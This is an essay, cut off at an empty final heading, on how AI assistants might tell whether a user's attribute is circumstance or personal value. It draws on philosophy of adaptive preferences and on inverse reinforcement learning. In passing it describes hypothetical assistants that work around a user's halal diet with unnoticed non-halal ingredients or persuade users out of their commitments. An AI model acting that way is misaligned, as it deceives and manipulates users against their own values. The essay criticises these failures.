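# Tests for Deciding Whether a User's Attribute Is Context or Value

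## What it means to treat an attribute as context or as value

AI assistants increasingly tailor their answers to a user's attributes, which are anything an assistant may know or infer about the user that could change its response, such as an allergy, a religion, an income or a political loyalty. An attribute is context when it changes which response best serves the user's goals but not the goals themselves. It is value when it is part of the standard by which the user judges a response or an outcome good. The two roles are hard to tell apart because they usually lead to the same answer. Three tests for sorting attributes grew out of work that philosophers, economists and lawyers have long done on closely related problems.

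A user who asks for a weekly meal plan may have mentioned, in this conversation or an earlier one, a tight budget, a halal diet and a peanut allergy. *A Closed-Loop Multi-Agent System Driven by LLMs for Meal-Level Personalized Nutrition Management* (2026) describes a meal planner that runs on large language models and keeps a file on the user. Its developers held the daily nutrition plan fixed and edited the file. When the file leaned towards Chinese dishes, the planner recommended Chinese staples, and when it leaned towards British dishes, the planner recommended British ones. The developers then typed "seafood allergy" into the allergy field and got a menu for someone who cannot eat seafood. For this purpose, the menu is right whether the user loves British food or merely lives near a shop that sells little else.

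### A model with two places to put things

A simple model shows why. The assistant considers possible responses r. Each response leads to an outcome o(r, c), which depends on the user's circumstances c. The user has a standard v, which gives every outcome a score. The assistant picks the response whose outcome scores best:

r* = argmax over r of v(o(r, c))

If the assistant is unsure of the circumstances, it averages the score over the ones it thinks possible, weighted by how likely each one is. Classifying an attribute means deciding whether it goes into c or v.

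The budget, the halal diet and the peanut allergy could each be treated as context or as value. The budget is context if the user has only £60 this week and a £90 plan would leave them without food on Friday. If the user prizes thrift and thinks a week is better for spending less, whatever their bank balance, the budget is a value. The diet is context if the user eats halal because the halal butcher sells the cheapest meat in the area, and a value if keeping to it is part of what makes a week of meals good. The allergy is naturally read as context, since peanuts make the user ill and the user wants to be well, though one can imagine somebody for whom avoiding peanuts matters in itself.

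Each of the three attributes can be context or value, so there are eight possible versions of this user. If the cheapest decent plan costs £58 and consists of lentils, rice, vegetables and halal chicken, with no peanuts, it suits all eight. A single request comes with only one set of circumstances, so we can learn from it which response is best in those circumstances, but very little about why.

Economists have faced the same ambiguity. Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, proposed treating tastes as stable over time and similar among people, and explaining differences in behaviour by differences in prices and incomes. In the terms of the model, they moved as much as they could into c. In one of their main examples, people who hear a lot of good music come to want more of it. Stigler and Becker explain this apparent change of taste as a change in price. They suppose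 that a listener produces "music appreciation" from listening time and acquired skill. Practice builds the skill, so an hour of listening yields more appreciation than it used to. This lowers the effective price of appreciation, and the listener consumes more of it with the same tastes as before.

One could explain a halal diet the same way, by saying that years of cooking and eating this way have made it easier to enjoy. Stigler and Becker concede that their thesis cannot be proved directly, and they ask readers to judge it by how useful its explanations are. That standard is fair for an economist who wants to explain what people buy, but it seems too weak for an assistant. A user who has become good at cooking a cuisine and a user who keeps a religious commitment may buy the same food for years and still want opposite advice when a cheaper butcher opens that isn't halal.

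The placements part when something changes:

| What changes | If the attribute is context | If the attribute is value |
|---|---|---|
| The budget doubles | The plan moves up to lamb, fish and better fruit | The plan stays cheap and the extra money goes unspent |
| A cheaper non-halal chicken comes on sale | The assistant swaps it in | The chicken is out of the running and its price is irrelevant |
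| The user asks whether to keep the diet at all | The assistant compares the cost and convenience of eating halal with the alternatives | No saving can settle the matter, and the assistant has to ask what the diet means to the user |

In the first two rows, a bigger budget or a cheaper chicken changes c but not v, which the model can handle. In the last row, the user is wondering whether to keep the diet, which puts v itself in question. The model has no way to represent a person who is reconsidering their own standard. If the diet is in v, the formula judges the option of dropping it by a standard that includes it, and so nearly assumes the answer. If the diet is in c, the formula treats a question about faith as a practical one, like where to buy meat.

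### Two ways to get it wrong

An assistant that treats a value as context works around what the user cares about. It treats the halal diet as an obstacle to a cheaper week of meals and looks for ways around it, such as non-halal chicken on days when the user eats alone, or a non-halal stock cube that nobody would notice. Each suggestion improves the plan according to the assistant's version of v. A more skilled assistant would not avoid this problem, because it would find more of these workarounds.

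The opposite error, treating context as a value, holds the user to a situation they would gladly leave. For example, the assistant may keep recommending lentils after the user finds a better-paying job because it assumes they value frugality. Users will probably find this error harder to spot. An observant Muslim who receives a pork recipe can see the mistake at once, but a user who can now afford lamb never sees the lamb recipes the assistant left out.

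Survey researchers have made this second mistake with whole populations. *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations* (Schwartz, 2023) discusses a widely used set of four questions that sorts people into "materialists", who put economic and physical security first, and "post-materialists", who put self-expression and quality of life first. One of the four items is "fighting rising prices". Schwartz reports that when Clarke and colleagues (1999) replaced it with "creating more jobs", the number of people in each group changed substantially. The jobs item produces more materialists when unemployment is high, and the prices item produces more when inflation is high. The survey's measure of values therefore partly reflected the state of the economy. An assistant reasons the same way when it concludes from a month of bargain-hunting that its user loves bargains.

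*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) describes an ideal assistant as one that enables a user's values to grow and change, through exploration, reflection or even drift, without manipulating or restricting them. Both errors violate this ideal. An assistant that mistakes the diet for a circumstance has a reason to talk the user out of it, and one that mistakes poverty for a value has a reason to keep the user's options narrow.

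Much of the research on personalisation has no way to record whether an attribute is context or value. *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2024) writes a personalised language model as p(w_t | w_<t, U_i), meaning that the model predicts each word from the words before it and from the user, U_i. The paper's list of benefits separates the two roles, placing knowledge of someone's medical history or budget under usefulness and giving respect for values its own entry, but the formula represents everything about the person with the single variable U_i. Kirk and colleagues do not claim that users would endorse the result on reflection, and they name "essentialism and profiling" among the risks.

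Zhang, Liu and August (2026), in *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, define user attributes to include both preferences, such as "user prefers bullet-points", and profile facts, such as "user is a Java developer". They count an attribute as relevant to a request if it would affect the response in any way. That suits their question, which is whether models and people pick out the same attributes, but it doesn't distinguish between the ways an attribute can matter. Experiments can also fail to separate context from value. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) mentions a study of everyday advice-seeking that combined demographics, values and personality into one factor.

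### What belongs in the standard

The traditional answer is that v should hold the ends a person wants for their own sake, and that anything the person wants as a means to something else follows from those ends and the circumstances. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) describes intrinsic value as the value a thing has "in itself" or "for its own sake", and extrinsic value as all other value. Avoiding peanuts is a means, because this user would have no reason to avoid them if they became harmless. Spending little is usually a means as well. For an observant user, the halal diet is an end or part of one, though they may also value it because it avoids conflict with their parents.

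Korsgaard (2012), in *Two distinctions in goodness*, warns that people often confuse two contrasts, one between intrinsic and extrinsic goodness and the other between ends and means. Something can be an end for someone and still owe its goodness to circumstances. For example, a user may treasure Friday dinner with a grandmother for its own sake, even though the same dinner would mean little if she moved away. The contrast between ends and means determines what goes into v, so an end that depends on circumstances still belongs there. Any test that looks for values by changing the circumstances must account for such ends.

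Psychologists have used generality to distinguish values from other attributes. *Are There Universal Aspects in the Structure and Contents of Human Values?* (Schwartz, 1994) defines values as "desirable transsituational goals" that vary in importance and serve as guiding principles in a person's life. A transsituational goal carries over from one situation to another, as honesty can matter at work, in sport and among friends. By this definition, security and independence are values, but thirst and a preference for blue ties are not.

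Values also need to be distinguished from beliefs. *AI and My Values* (Yun, Su and Wang, 2026) tested how well a chatbot could work out people's values from a month of casual messages. It separates values (what one deems important) from beliefs (what one views as true) and preferences (what one selects over another). Schwartz calls values beliefs, but he means emotionally charged beliefs about which goals are desirable. The user who keeps a halal diet has all three. They believe that God forbids pork, care about living as God asks, and pick the lentil soup over the bacon roll. They may also hold ordinary factual beliefs about food, for example that a certain yoghurt contains no pork gelatine. If the belief about the yoghurt is false, the assistant can correct it without challenging anything the user cares about.

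Schwartz's definition fits the two-place model only loosely. By his criteria, the halal diet is not a value, because a rule about meat concerns specific actions. It expresses the basic value he calls tradition, whose markers include being devout. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (Poole and Jahanbakhsh, 2026) describes a system that represents each user by weights on 19 Schwartz values, taken from a 57-item questionnaire. For each request, the system multiplies the user's weight on each value by that value's relevance to the request (0, 0.5 or 1), then steers the response towards the two values with the highest products. In the paper's tests on dilemmas where values conflict, this matched users' value profiles better than giving the model their age, gender, politics and ethnicity. For a meal plan, the profile would be too coarse, because it could show that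 the user cares about tradition without showing which meat to buy.

The role of value is wider than Schwartz's concept and can include tastes. A dislike of coriander is not a guiding principle, but it is part of how a user judges a dinner, so it can have the role of value in a meal plan.

Values are "transsituational", but circumstances can still change them. Schwartz writes in *Basic Human Values* that people typically adapt their values to their circumstances. They give more importance to values they can easily attain and less to values they are blocked from pursuing, so people whose jobs give them freedom of choice come to care more about self-direction. Material security and power are exceptions, because hardship makes people value them more. Context can therefore shape values over the years. Someone who starts budgeting out of necessity may come to disapprove of waste for good, and an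 assistant that correctly classified the budget as context at the start would by then be wrong.

### The three tests

Each test replaces the question of what a value is with a narrower question about the user's relation to the attribute:

- Persistence test: if the user would keep the attribute when the circumstances around it changed, it is a value, and if the user would let it go, it is context.
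- Endorsement test: if the user would endorse being reasoned out of the attribute, it is context, and if the user would not, it is a value.
- Origin test: if the user chose the attribute, it is a value, and if birth, upbringing or misfortune imposed it, it is context.

If the question has no clear answer, the verdict is undetermined. The peanut allergy is context on all three tests, and so is the tight budget for most people. The tests can give different results for the halal diet. A user born into a Muslim family might keep the diet in any country and at any income, might reject the idea of being argued out of it, and might never have chosen it. The diet would then be a value on the persistence and endorsement tests but context on the origin test.

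The tests long predate AI assistants and come from debates about autonomy (what makes a desire a person's own), justice (which disadvantages people should have to bear themselves) and choice (what people's decisions under constraint reveal about what they want). No published study seems to have applied all three tests to users of AI assistants, though several recent papers come close to applying one.

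*PairPref* (2026) is the closest to the persistence test. Each item in this benchmark keeps a user's preference and request fixed and varies the situation, so that the preference should guide the answer in one version and be set aside in the other. Because the preference stays valid in both versions, *PairPref* measures whether an assistant applies a preference only when it should, while the persistence test concerns whether the user would still have it. *HabitusMem* (2026), a study of how assistants remember users, includes probes that contrast conditional with unconditional preferences, and things people bought for themselves with gifts they bought for others. An assistant would need to make these distinctions before it could run a persistence test.

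*Constructive Alignment* (2026) is the closest work to the endorsement test. It evaluates a whole course of interaction by how far the user supports it at the end, given the preferences they hold then. The weakness of using this criterion alone is that a user whom a persuasive assistant had talked out of the halal diet might look back with approval, because they would be judging by preferences the assistant produced. The endorsement test instead relies on the user's judgment before the reasoning starts.

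The origin test has the weakest counterpart. *MemBubble* (2026), a benchmark on how memory affects the diversity of an assistant's answers, includes instructions for deciding which remembered facts are clear and stable preferences. They exclude any "preference" that is only the default of the language or culture in which the conversation took place, probably because a cultural default reveals little about the particular user. The origin test is much stricter, since it would count the halal diet as context even if the user had stated it in every conversation, as long as they had grown up with it and never chosen it.

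## The persistence test: would the user keep the attribute if circumstances changed?

The persistence test rests on a common-sense idea: when their situation changes, people hold on to what they care about and drop what they were only putting up with. It has four steps:

1. Name the attribute, for example "buys the cheapest food in the shop".
2. Name the circumstance to vary, for example income.
3. Hold the rest of the user's life fixed.
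4. Ask whether the user would still have the attribute. A yes makes it a value, and a no makes it context.

Suppose a care worker on £1,500 a month plans her meals around whatever the supermarket has marked down, and then an aunt leaves her £200,000. Her thrift was context if she stops looking at the reduced shelf, but a value if she still shops there and winces when a friend throws away half a loaf.

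In real cases, the result may be mixed. She might start buying fish and still hate waste, in which case "thrifty" covered two attributes, only one of which passes the test. It is also hard to change only her wealth, because a legacy can affect the rest of her life. Her brother may now ask her to pay off his debts. If she keeps living cheaply to help him, her thrift has survived for a new reason, and the test wrongly counts it as a value. The result also depends on when the test is applied. In the first month she may shop as before because she isn't yet used to having money, and after ten years of comfort she may have lost a sincere dislike of waste.

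The question in the last step can also be read as either a request to predict what the care worker would be like if she were rich or a question about what she wants now for herself if she becomes rich. She might predict that money would make her wasteful but hope that it doesn't.

### Wanting something even if one stops wanting it

In *Reasons and Persons*, the philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) separates desires that are "conditional on their own persistence" from desires that are not. If he wants to swim when the moon rises tonight, he probably wants this only if he still feels like swimming then. Many desires that we expect to enjoy fulfilling are like this, because fulfilling them would not satisfy us once we no longer had them.

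Other desires carry no such condition. Parfit imagines meeting a stranger on a train who tells him about her ambitions. By the end of the journey he strongly wants her to succeed, though he knows that they will never meet again and that the desire will fade. He wants her to succeed whether or not he still cares by then. The desire won't last long after he leaves the train, so the persistence test counts it as context. But if he asks an assistant during the journey to find a grant she could apply for, he will judge the answer by whether it helps her succeed, so a short-lived desire can be a value while it lasts.

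The distinction matters most when a user asks for advice about a future in which they may have changed. Suppose a desire has weight w for the user today, and the user will still have it in ten years with probability p. In a ten-year plan, the desire has a weight of roughly p × w if it is conditional on its own persistence, and w if it is unconditional, however small p is. A 25-year-old who loves nightclubs and wants to buy a flat for the long term should probably give the clubs less weight when choosing one. To take another of Parfit's examples, a user who has given money for decades to preserve Venice may want the city saved even if they later lose interest in it.

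The persistence test estimates p but does not account for the difference between the two formulas. For example, an observant Muslim user might be choosing between a job in a town with a mosque and halal butchers and a better-paid job in a town with neither. The user expects that after some years in the second town they would gradually stop keeping halal. The persistence test therefore classes the diet as context, and an assistant relying on that result would treat it as a matter of cost and convenience and recommend the better-paid job. But if the user believes that keeping halal is part of living as God asks, expecting to stop is a reason to turn that job down.

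Parfit argues for siding with the user's present view in such cases. In an example he takes from Thomas Nagel, a young man values spontaneity, risk and strong emotions but believes that in twenty years he will value security, status and wealth. The young man could treat both sets of values as mere preferences and make sure he can still become respectable later. Parfit objects that he would be giving equal weight to what he believes is justified and what he believes is worthless. Parfit concludes that where a desire rests on an ideal or a moral belief, a rational person must give priority to the ideals they now accept. If the young man thought he would grow wiser with age, and knew which view he would reach, he would in effect have changed his mind already.

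The argument covers only desires that depend on such judgments. In another of Parfit's examples, the narrator wanted above all to be a poet from age 7 to 24, and wanted this even if he later lost the desire. He then lost it without deciding that poetry was less worthwhile. Parfit thinks most of us would find it hard to believe that the narrator now has a strong reason to write poems. An unconditional desire can therefore guide plans made while the user has it, but once it is gone, the user has much less reason to act on it.

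An assistant can ask the user Parfit's question directly: "Would you want this even if you stopped caring about it?" For the Muslim user with two job offers, the answer would be more useful than a forecast of what they will eat in ten years.

### Sour grapes

An attribute can also look like a value only because the user has no alternative. In La Fontaine's fable, a starving fox cannot reach some ripe grapes and declares them too green. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the social theorist Jon Elster calls a preference that has adjusted in this way to what is available an adaptive preference. The fox thinks the grapes are too green only because he can't have them, so his opinion is a poor justification for keeping them from him. The process Elster describes is unconscious, and LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* describes it as one of several types of adaptation, triggered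 by the discomfort of wanting something out of reach.

A user who has never had money for travel may say that holidays abroad are overrated only because they can't afford them. An assistant could easily record this as a dislike of travel and never mention a cheap ferry. The persistence test seems well suited to this case, because it involves asking what the user would want if they had the money.

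In an essay also called "Sour grapes", Elster contrasts adaptation with character planning, in which people deliberately shape their desires to fit what they can get, as the Stoics recommended. He thinks character planning is compatible with autonomy but adaptation threatens it. He admits he has no general criterion for an autonomous want, so he looks for signs that would at least rule out adaptation.

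If someone wants to do something and knows they are free to do it or not, a lack of alternatives cannot have produced the want. A user who keeps a halal diet in a city full of other food, with nobody to stop them eating it, passes this check without answering a hypothetical question. A weaker sign is that the person also wants things they cannot have, which suggests that their wants don't generally shrink to fit their options. Even the stronger sign rules out only adaptation, and as Elster says, other disreputable mechanisms may still have shaped the want.

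Elster tentatively adds a condition on how rankings may change. Let S₁ and S₂ be two sets of available options, and let P₁ and P₂ be the strict preferences the person has when facing each of them. Then there should be no two options x and y, available or not, for which

x P₁ y and y P₂ x

A fox who gives up on grapes may become indifferent between things he can no longer get, but his preference for raspberries over strawberries should not reverse. Elster also describes a civilian who would rather be free than be a prisoner in a concentration camp, and would rather be a prisoner than a guard. Once inside the camp, he ranks being a guard first, being free second and being a prisoner last, even though losing the option of freedom gave him no reason to rank being a guard above being free.

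When better options arrive and the preference disappears, Elster allows that the person may have stopped fitting their preferences to their options, or may have adapted again to the new ones. He illustrates the first possibility with a stylised story of the Industrial Revolution. Before industrialisation, people think their own way of life is the best of those on offer. Afterwards, they prefer industrial society to the old one and want a still richer society that they can't yet have. They are also more frustrated and, on Elster's assumptions, less satisfied overall. He takes their wanting more than they can have as evidence that they are no longer adapting, and he thinks the gain in autonomy can outweigh the loss of satisfaction.

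This seriously complicates the persistence test. If the care worker stops being thrifty after her inheritance, she may be doing what she wanted all along, or she may have taken on the tastes of people with money. The test classifies her thrift as context either way. Formal theories of preference change don't yet distinguish these cases. *Three Analyses of Sour Grapes* concludes that they give no reliable account of adaptive preferences.

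Elster distinguishes adaptation from learning by whether the change in preference is reversible. Suppose someone moves from the country to the city and comes to prefer city life. If they move back and soon prefer the country again, their preference had adapted to the available options. If they had learned something about city life, the preference should survive the return, because they still know it. This check therefore requires circumstances to change and then change back, whereas the persistence test as usually stated involves only one change. People who have gone through such changes offer better evidence than answers to a hypothetical question.

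Breakey (2010), in *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight*, explains why some of these preferences reverse so fast. He distinguishes five ways circumstances can change what people want or how they act on it. The table applies them to a user who lost a well-paid job and no longer mentions holidays abroad. Its last column gives the behaviour expected from each.

| What happened | How the user might put it | What to expect when the money returns |
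|---|---|---|
| Moral condemnation | "I would love to go, but flying is wrong." | The user stays at home and still wants to go |
| Resignation | "What I want makes no difference." | The user may ask for nothing, though the wish never went away |
| Hellenistic adaptation, named after the Stoics and Epicureans | "Wanting it made me miserable, so I stopped." | The wish may or may not come back |
| Sour grapes, which Breakey treats as a false belief | "Holidays abroad are no good for anyone." | The user declines until a trip shows otherwise |
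| A habit of dwelling on the defects | "I only think of queues and sunburn." | The dislike soon falls away |

The user in the last row wanted to travel all along, but dislike hid the desire. The persistence test works well for that user because the first affordable trip reveals it. The test works badly for resigned users, because they may stay home even after the money returns, just as a user who objects to flying may. An assistant that tracks only bookings will conclude that both prefer staying home.

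### Jayamma and the debate over adapted preferences

Nussbaum (2001), in *Adaptive preferences and women's options*, argues that some existing preferences are a bad basis for social policy, including some that women hold about their own lives. One example is Jayamma, who carried bricks at a kiln in Kerala, India. The kiln paid women less than men for heavier work and gave them no chance of promotion. Jayamma did not protest, because she thought this was how things were and would remain.

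Nussbaum does not think that adjusting to one's limits is bad in itself. A child who gives up the wish to fly like a bird has adapted and is better off for it. Terlazzo (2014) explains in *The Perfectionism of Nussbaum's Adaptive Preferences* that Nussbaum distinguishes the child from Jayamma by appealing to a theory of justice and central goods, which specifies what treatment people have a right to expect from others. On this view, Jayamma's acceptance is suspect because people are entitled to fair treatment at work but not to the ability to fly.

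The persistence test alone cannot distinguish these two forms of contentment, because both would fail it. If humans could fly, the child's old wish might return, and if women at the kiln could be promoted, Jayamma might want promotion. Nussbaum tells the two apart by first deciding which goods matter, a decision an assistant would have to make on its users' behalf. Terlazzo sees a danger of disrespect in this, because Nussbaum's approach may not count a person's considered preferences as valuable when they conflict with her list of goods. The approach still forces nobody to live by the list, since it asks governments only to offer people opportunities and let them decide whether to use them.

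Serene Khader gives a fuller account in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011) and includes a version of the persistence test in her definition. Roughly, a preference is adaptive in the troubling sense if it is inconsistent with a person's basic flourishing, formed under conditions that were bad for flourishing, and might be given up after the person scrutinised it and experienced better conditions. Because of the last requirement, the definition excludes the preferences of people who would keep an unusual way of life even with good alternatives. The first two requirements rest on a conception of human good, so Terlazzo extends her criticism of Nussbaum to Khader.

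Breakey questions whether the preferences of women like Jayamma have changed at all. He discusses Vasanti, another of Nussbaum's cases, who stayed in an abusive marriage and saw abuse as painful and bad but also as part of a woman's lot. She hated the abuse but had resigned herself to it. The same reading fits Jayamma, whose silence about her pay is weak evidence that she was content with it. If Breakey is right, an assistant that hears "that's just how it is here" from an underpaid user should record a belief about what is possible, which is context, rather than a preference for low pay.

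Some preferences really do change, though, and philosophers disagree about whether these deserve less respect. Donald Bruckner, whose 2009 defence of adaptive preferences Breakey draws on, says that such a preference is rational if the person would endorse it after examining it. They need not have acquired it autonomously, as long as they could keep it autonomously. A user who stopped wanting children after learning that they could not have any, and who on reflection is glad to have stopped, would meet this standard. Bruckner's standard lets us respect the life this user has made without asking what they would want if they were fertile. Its weakness is that a person who has learned that their wishes count for nothing may sincerely endorse that belief on reflection.

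Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, looks instead at what explains the preference. He calls an influence covert if it could explain the preference only if it were hidden from the person. The fox can't go on believing that the grapes are sour once he sees that he believes it only because they are out of reach. Colburn argues that adaptation is always covert and character planning never is. This follows from his view of autonomy as deciding for oneself what is valuable and living by that decision, and he acknowledges that a reader with a different view may not be persuaded.

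Colburn's example of a planner is a constantly hungry person who deliberately cultivates a taste for cheap food so that she can eat as much as possible. She knows why she has the taste, and on Colburn's account it is her own. If she got a good salary, she might well let it go because she would no longer need it. She formed the taste more deliberately than most people form theirs, but it is context under the persistence test, so autonomy and persistence are separate properties.

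In "Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring" (2017), Dale Dorsey argues that adaptation does not explain what is wrong with the troubling preferences. The examples above fit this. Jayamma's case is troubling because her pay is unfair and she believes nothing can change it, and the fox's because it has a false belief about grapes. An assistant can address these problems directly, by telling an underpaid user about equal pay law or by mentioning that this year's grapes are sweet. If the user still doesn't want the grapes, the preference's adaptive origin is a weak reason to override it.

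### Three ways the test fails

The test can misclassify a lasting fact as a value. A user with a peanut allergy will still have it after a pay rise, a divorce or a move to another country, so the allergy counts as a value if "keep" only means "still have". It counts as context if we instead imagine a safe cure and ask whether the user would choose to stay allergic. Choosing the right change fixes this case, but habits are harder to classify. Suppose a user shops on Thursdays because their family always did. No one makes them do it and they could stop at any time, but they would probably keep doing it after a pay rise or a move. They would also accept a Tuesday delivery without regret. The habit passes both the persistence test and Elster's check for freedom to do otherwise, even though it isn't part of the standard by which they judge a week's shopping.

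The test can also make the opposite mistake and count a value as context, because some values ought to change with circumstances. Suppose a user spends every Sunday with a frail mother and asks for jobs within half an hour of the mother's home. After the mother dies, the user takes a job 200 miles away. The test counts the distance limit as context because it disappeared when circumstances changed. But an assistant that had treated it as context while the mother was alive would have looked for ways around it, such as a paid companion for her on Sundays and a better job further away. The user would have been right to find this offensive, because the duty to the mother was real, even though it ended, as duties to particular people do.

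A defender of the test could count the user's duty as a value by writing the circumstance into it, but the same change would make any attribute pass. The duty becomes "looking after my mother while she needs me", which survived her death because it never required anything once she was gone. In general, if an attribute a depends on a circumstance c, we can replace a with "a if c", which no change in c can remove. The care worker's thrift becomes "spend little when poor", and she still lives by that rule after the legacy, so even the most reluctant thrift counts as a value. The defender therefore needs a reason to build the condition into the duty but not into the thrift, which requires distinguishing what a person wants from the conditions under which they want it.

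The third failure concerns the choice of circumstance. If the care worker's pay rises by £5 a month, nearly all her attributes survive. If she had grown up in another century on another continent, almost none would. A little set notation makes the problem precise. Let K be the set of changes the test considers, and let V(K) be the set of attributes that survive every change in K. Then

if K₁ ⊆ K₂, then V(K₂) ⊆ V(K₁)

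Considering more changes can only shorten the list of values, from every attribute the user has when no changes are considered to almost none when enough are. A user might keep a halal diet after their income doubled and they moved abroad, but not during a famine. Islamic law permits forbidden food to someone who would otherwise starve, so giving up the diet in a famine would not show that the user had treated it as a matter of convenience. Anyone who wants a boundary between context and value has to set a limit on K.

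### Choosing which circumstances to vary

If the test varies only the circumstances that are likely to change, its results depend on how settled the user's life is. Suppose two people keep a halal diet for the same reasons, and both would give it up if they moved somewhere halal food is hard to find. If one has a secure job and the other is about to make such a move, the test would classify the diet as a value for the first person and context for the second. This is the most neutral way to choose which circumstances to vary, because an assistant could estimate from ordinary data how often people move house, lose jobs or fall ill, without any view about what the user values. It is also good for predicting which attributes will last, which helps in deciding how often to update a profile, but it doesn't separate context from value.

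Another option is to vary the circumstance that produced the attribute. Low pay produced the care worker's thrift, so we ask whether she would stay thrifty if she were paid more. This also works for the fox. But for a user born into a Muslim family, upbringing produced the diet, and without that upbringing the user probably wouldn't keep it. Applied consistently, the rule turns the persistence test into something close to the origin test and reclassifies most religion, language and family feeling as context. One could exempt upbringing by arguing that it forms a person while poverty only constrains them. That may be right for many people, but it requires deciding which influences belong to the self, which the test was supposed to determine.

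Elster's work suggests a narrower rule: give the user more options, make sure they know about them, and change nothing else. This is the best of the candidates because it excludes famines, brain injuries and imaginary childhoods, and targets the case where the test is most useful, a user who has stopped wanting what they couldn't have. Even so, someone has to decide which options to add. If the power of flight counted, the test would class a contented child with the fox who dismissed the grapes he couldn't reach. Or suppose a user keeps the diet partly because dropping it would hurt their parents. Is "eat what you like and your parents won't mind" a legitimate extra option? It is if the parents' disapproval is a penalty, since that is a constraint to remove, but if the user cares about their parents' feelings for the parents' own sake, removing the disapproval removes part of what the user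 values. The assistant therefore has to know why the disapproval matters to the user before it can apply the test.

Nussbaum and Khader would choose the options by asking which ones matter to a good human life. This openly value-based test excludes flying and includes equal pay. They are assessing social policy and development work, where some shared account of basic goods may be unavoidable. An assistant that used such an account to sort an individual user's attributes would replace the user's standard with someone else's.

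The assistant could also ask the user which changes would make the attribute pointless. The care worker might answer, "If I had money I'd stop tomorrow," or she might say that waste is wrong whoever pays for it. Using the user's values to choose the circumstance makes the test circular as a definition, but the question is still a good way to learn about her because each answer gives her reason for being thrifty. Once the assistant has that reason, it no longer needs the test.

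None of these rules can determine which circumstances to vary without assuming something about the user's values. This matters less when the user specifies the change in her request. If a care worker inherits money and asks how to adjust her budget, the assistant only has to find out whether she wants to keep shopping as she does. But if a developer wants to label her thrift as context or value once and store the label in a permanent profile, the developer has to choose the change, and a different choice could reverse the label.

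## What choices made in changed circumstances can show

An assistant can apply the persistence test without asking the user anything, by watching what they do when their circumstances actually change. If the care worker inherits her £200,000 and still buys marked-down food, that seems to be good evidence that she values thrift, though not conclusive, because her shopping depends on her circumstances, her beliefs about them and what she wants. She may be buying cheap food because she hates waste, or because she wrongly expects to lose half the legacy in tax.

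Machine learning researchers study this problem as inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function, which scores what happens at each step, and a system learns behaviour that earns a high total. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward function from the behaviour. The reward function corresponds to the standard v in the two-place model, and the environment, meaning the available actions and what each is likely to lead to, corresponds to the circumstances c.

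An assistant can often do without the reward function. If nothing changes, it can predict next week's shopping by copying last week's. According to *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), most earlier work learned from a single fixed environment. Copying fails when the environment changes. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) connects this with the economist Robert Lucas's 1976 warning that people revise their decision rules when policy changes, so a pattern found under the old policy can mislead under the new one. Predicting what people will do in a new setting therefore requires knowing the goals behind their earlier choices.

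### Why one setting is not enough

Cao and colleagues work out exactly how much a single setting leaves open. They assume an agent who usually picks the better action but sometimes picks a worse one, and they suppose that we know everything about its behaviour and its environment. The reward for taking action a in situation s must then have the form

f(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + W(s) − γ E[W(s′)]

Here π(a|s) is how often the agent takes action a in situation s, λ is how noisy its choices are, and γ is how much it cares about the future. W(s) is how good it is for the agent to be in situation s, counting everything that may follow, and E[W(s′)] is the average of W over the situations it may end up in next. We can't determine W from the behaviour we saw, because for any function W, some reward function produces exactly that behaviour.

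With 10 situations and 3 actions in each, there are 30 rewards to find. The behaviour supplies only 20 independent numbers, because the probabilities of the three actions in each situation have to add up to 1. That leaves 10 numbers free, one for each situation.

An action can appeal to someone as an end in itself or as a means to something else, and behaviour in one setting reveals only its total appeal. An assistant needs to know how much each contributes. Even a perfect record of the care worker's shopping, kept for decades on the same wage, would not show whether she wants to be thrifty or wants what thrift lets her afford.

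### A worked example with two settings

Suppose she chooses each week between a cheap basket of food and a dear one. Let e be how much more she likes the cheap basket in itself, and let m be what the money she saves is worth to her later. If we set the noise level λ to 1, the model gives

log(P(cheap) / P(dear)) = e + m

She picks the cheap basket in 90% of weeks. The odds are 9 to 1, so e + m is the natural logarithm of 9, or about 2.2. She may simply like living cheaply (e = 2.2, m = 0), or she may pick the cheap basket only because she needs the money (e = 0, m = 2.2). She may even dislike the cheap food (e = −1) and badly need the money (m = 3.2).

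Now her employer starts paying for her food with a card whose balance expires every Sunday. The baskets cost the same, but money she doesn't spend is lost, so m drops out and the logarithm of the odds equals e alone. What she does with the card settles both numbers:

| Weeks in which she picks the cheap basket with the card | e | m | Verdict on her thrift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.2 | 0 | Value |
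| 75% | 1.1 | 1.1 | Value, but her circumstances doubled its effect |
| 50% | 0 | 2.2 | Context |
| 27% | −1.0 | 3.2 | Context, and she would rather eat something else |

The calculation assumes that she wants the same things before and after the card arrives, that her choices are as noisy as before, and that she knows the balance expires. If nobody told her it expires, she will keep buying the cheap basket in 90% of weeks, and we will wrongly infer that she prefers cheap food when she only has a false belief about the card.

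Cao and colleagues' general result works the same way. Suppose an agent with one reward function acts in two environments that differ in where actions lead, or in how heavily the agent discounts the future. If the environments differ enough, the agent's behaviour in both determines the reward function, except for a constant that could be added to every reward. Roughly, the environments differ enough if no way of shifting worth among the situations would leave behaviour unchanged in both. Two environments usually suffice, because each action in each situation gives an equation and there are normally more equations than unknowns.

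A small difference may formally satisfy the condition and still be useless. Suppose the card takes back only 5% of the unspent balance. The care worker will now pick the cheap basket in about 89% of weeks if she saves purely for the money, and in 90% if she purely enjoys thrift. It would take thousands of weekly shops to tell these apart. Cao and colleagues make the general point that errors in estimating behaviour can make the answer unreliable when the two environments are too alike. Adding more changes rules out more attributes, as the persistence test showed, but an observer learns almost nothing from very small ones. A legacy of £200,000 is informative because it changes so much, but for the same reason it may change what she wants.

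### Choosing which settings to observe

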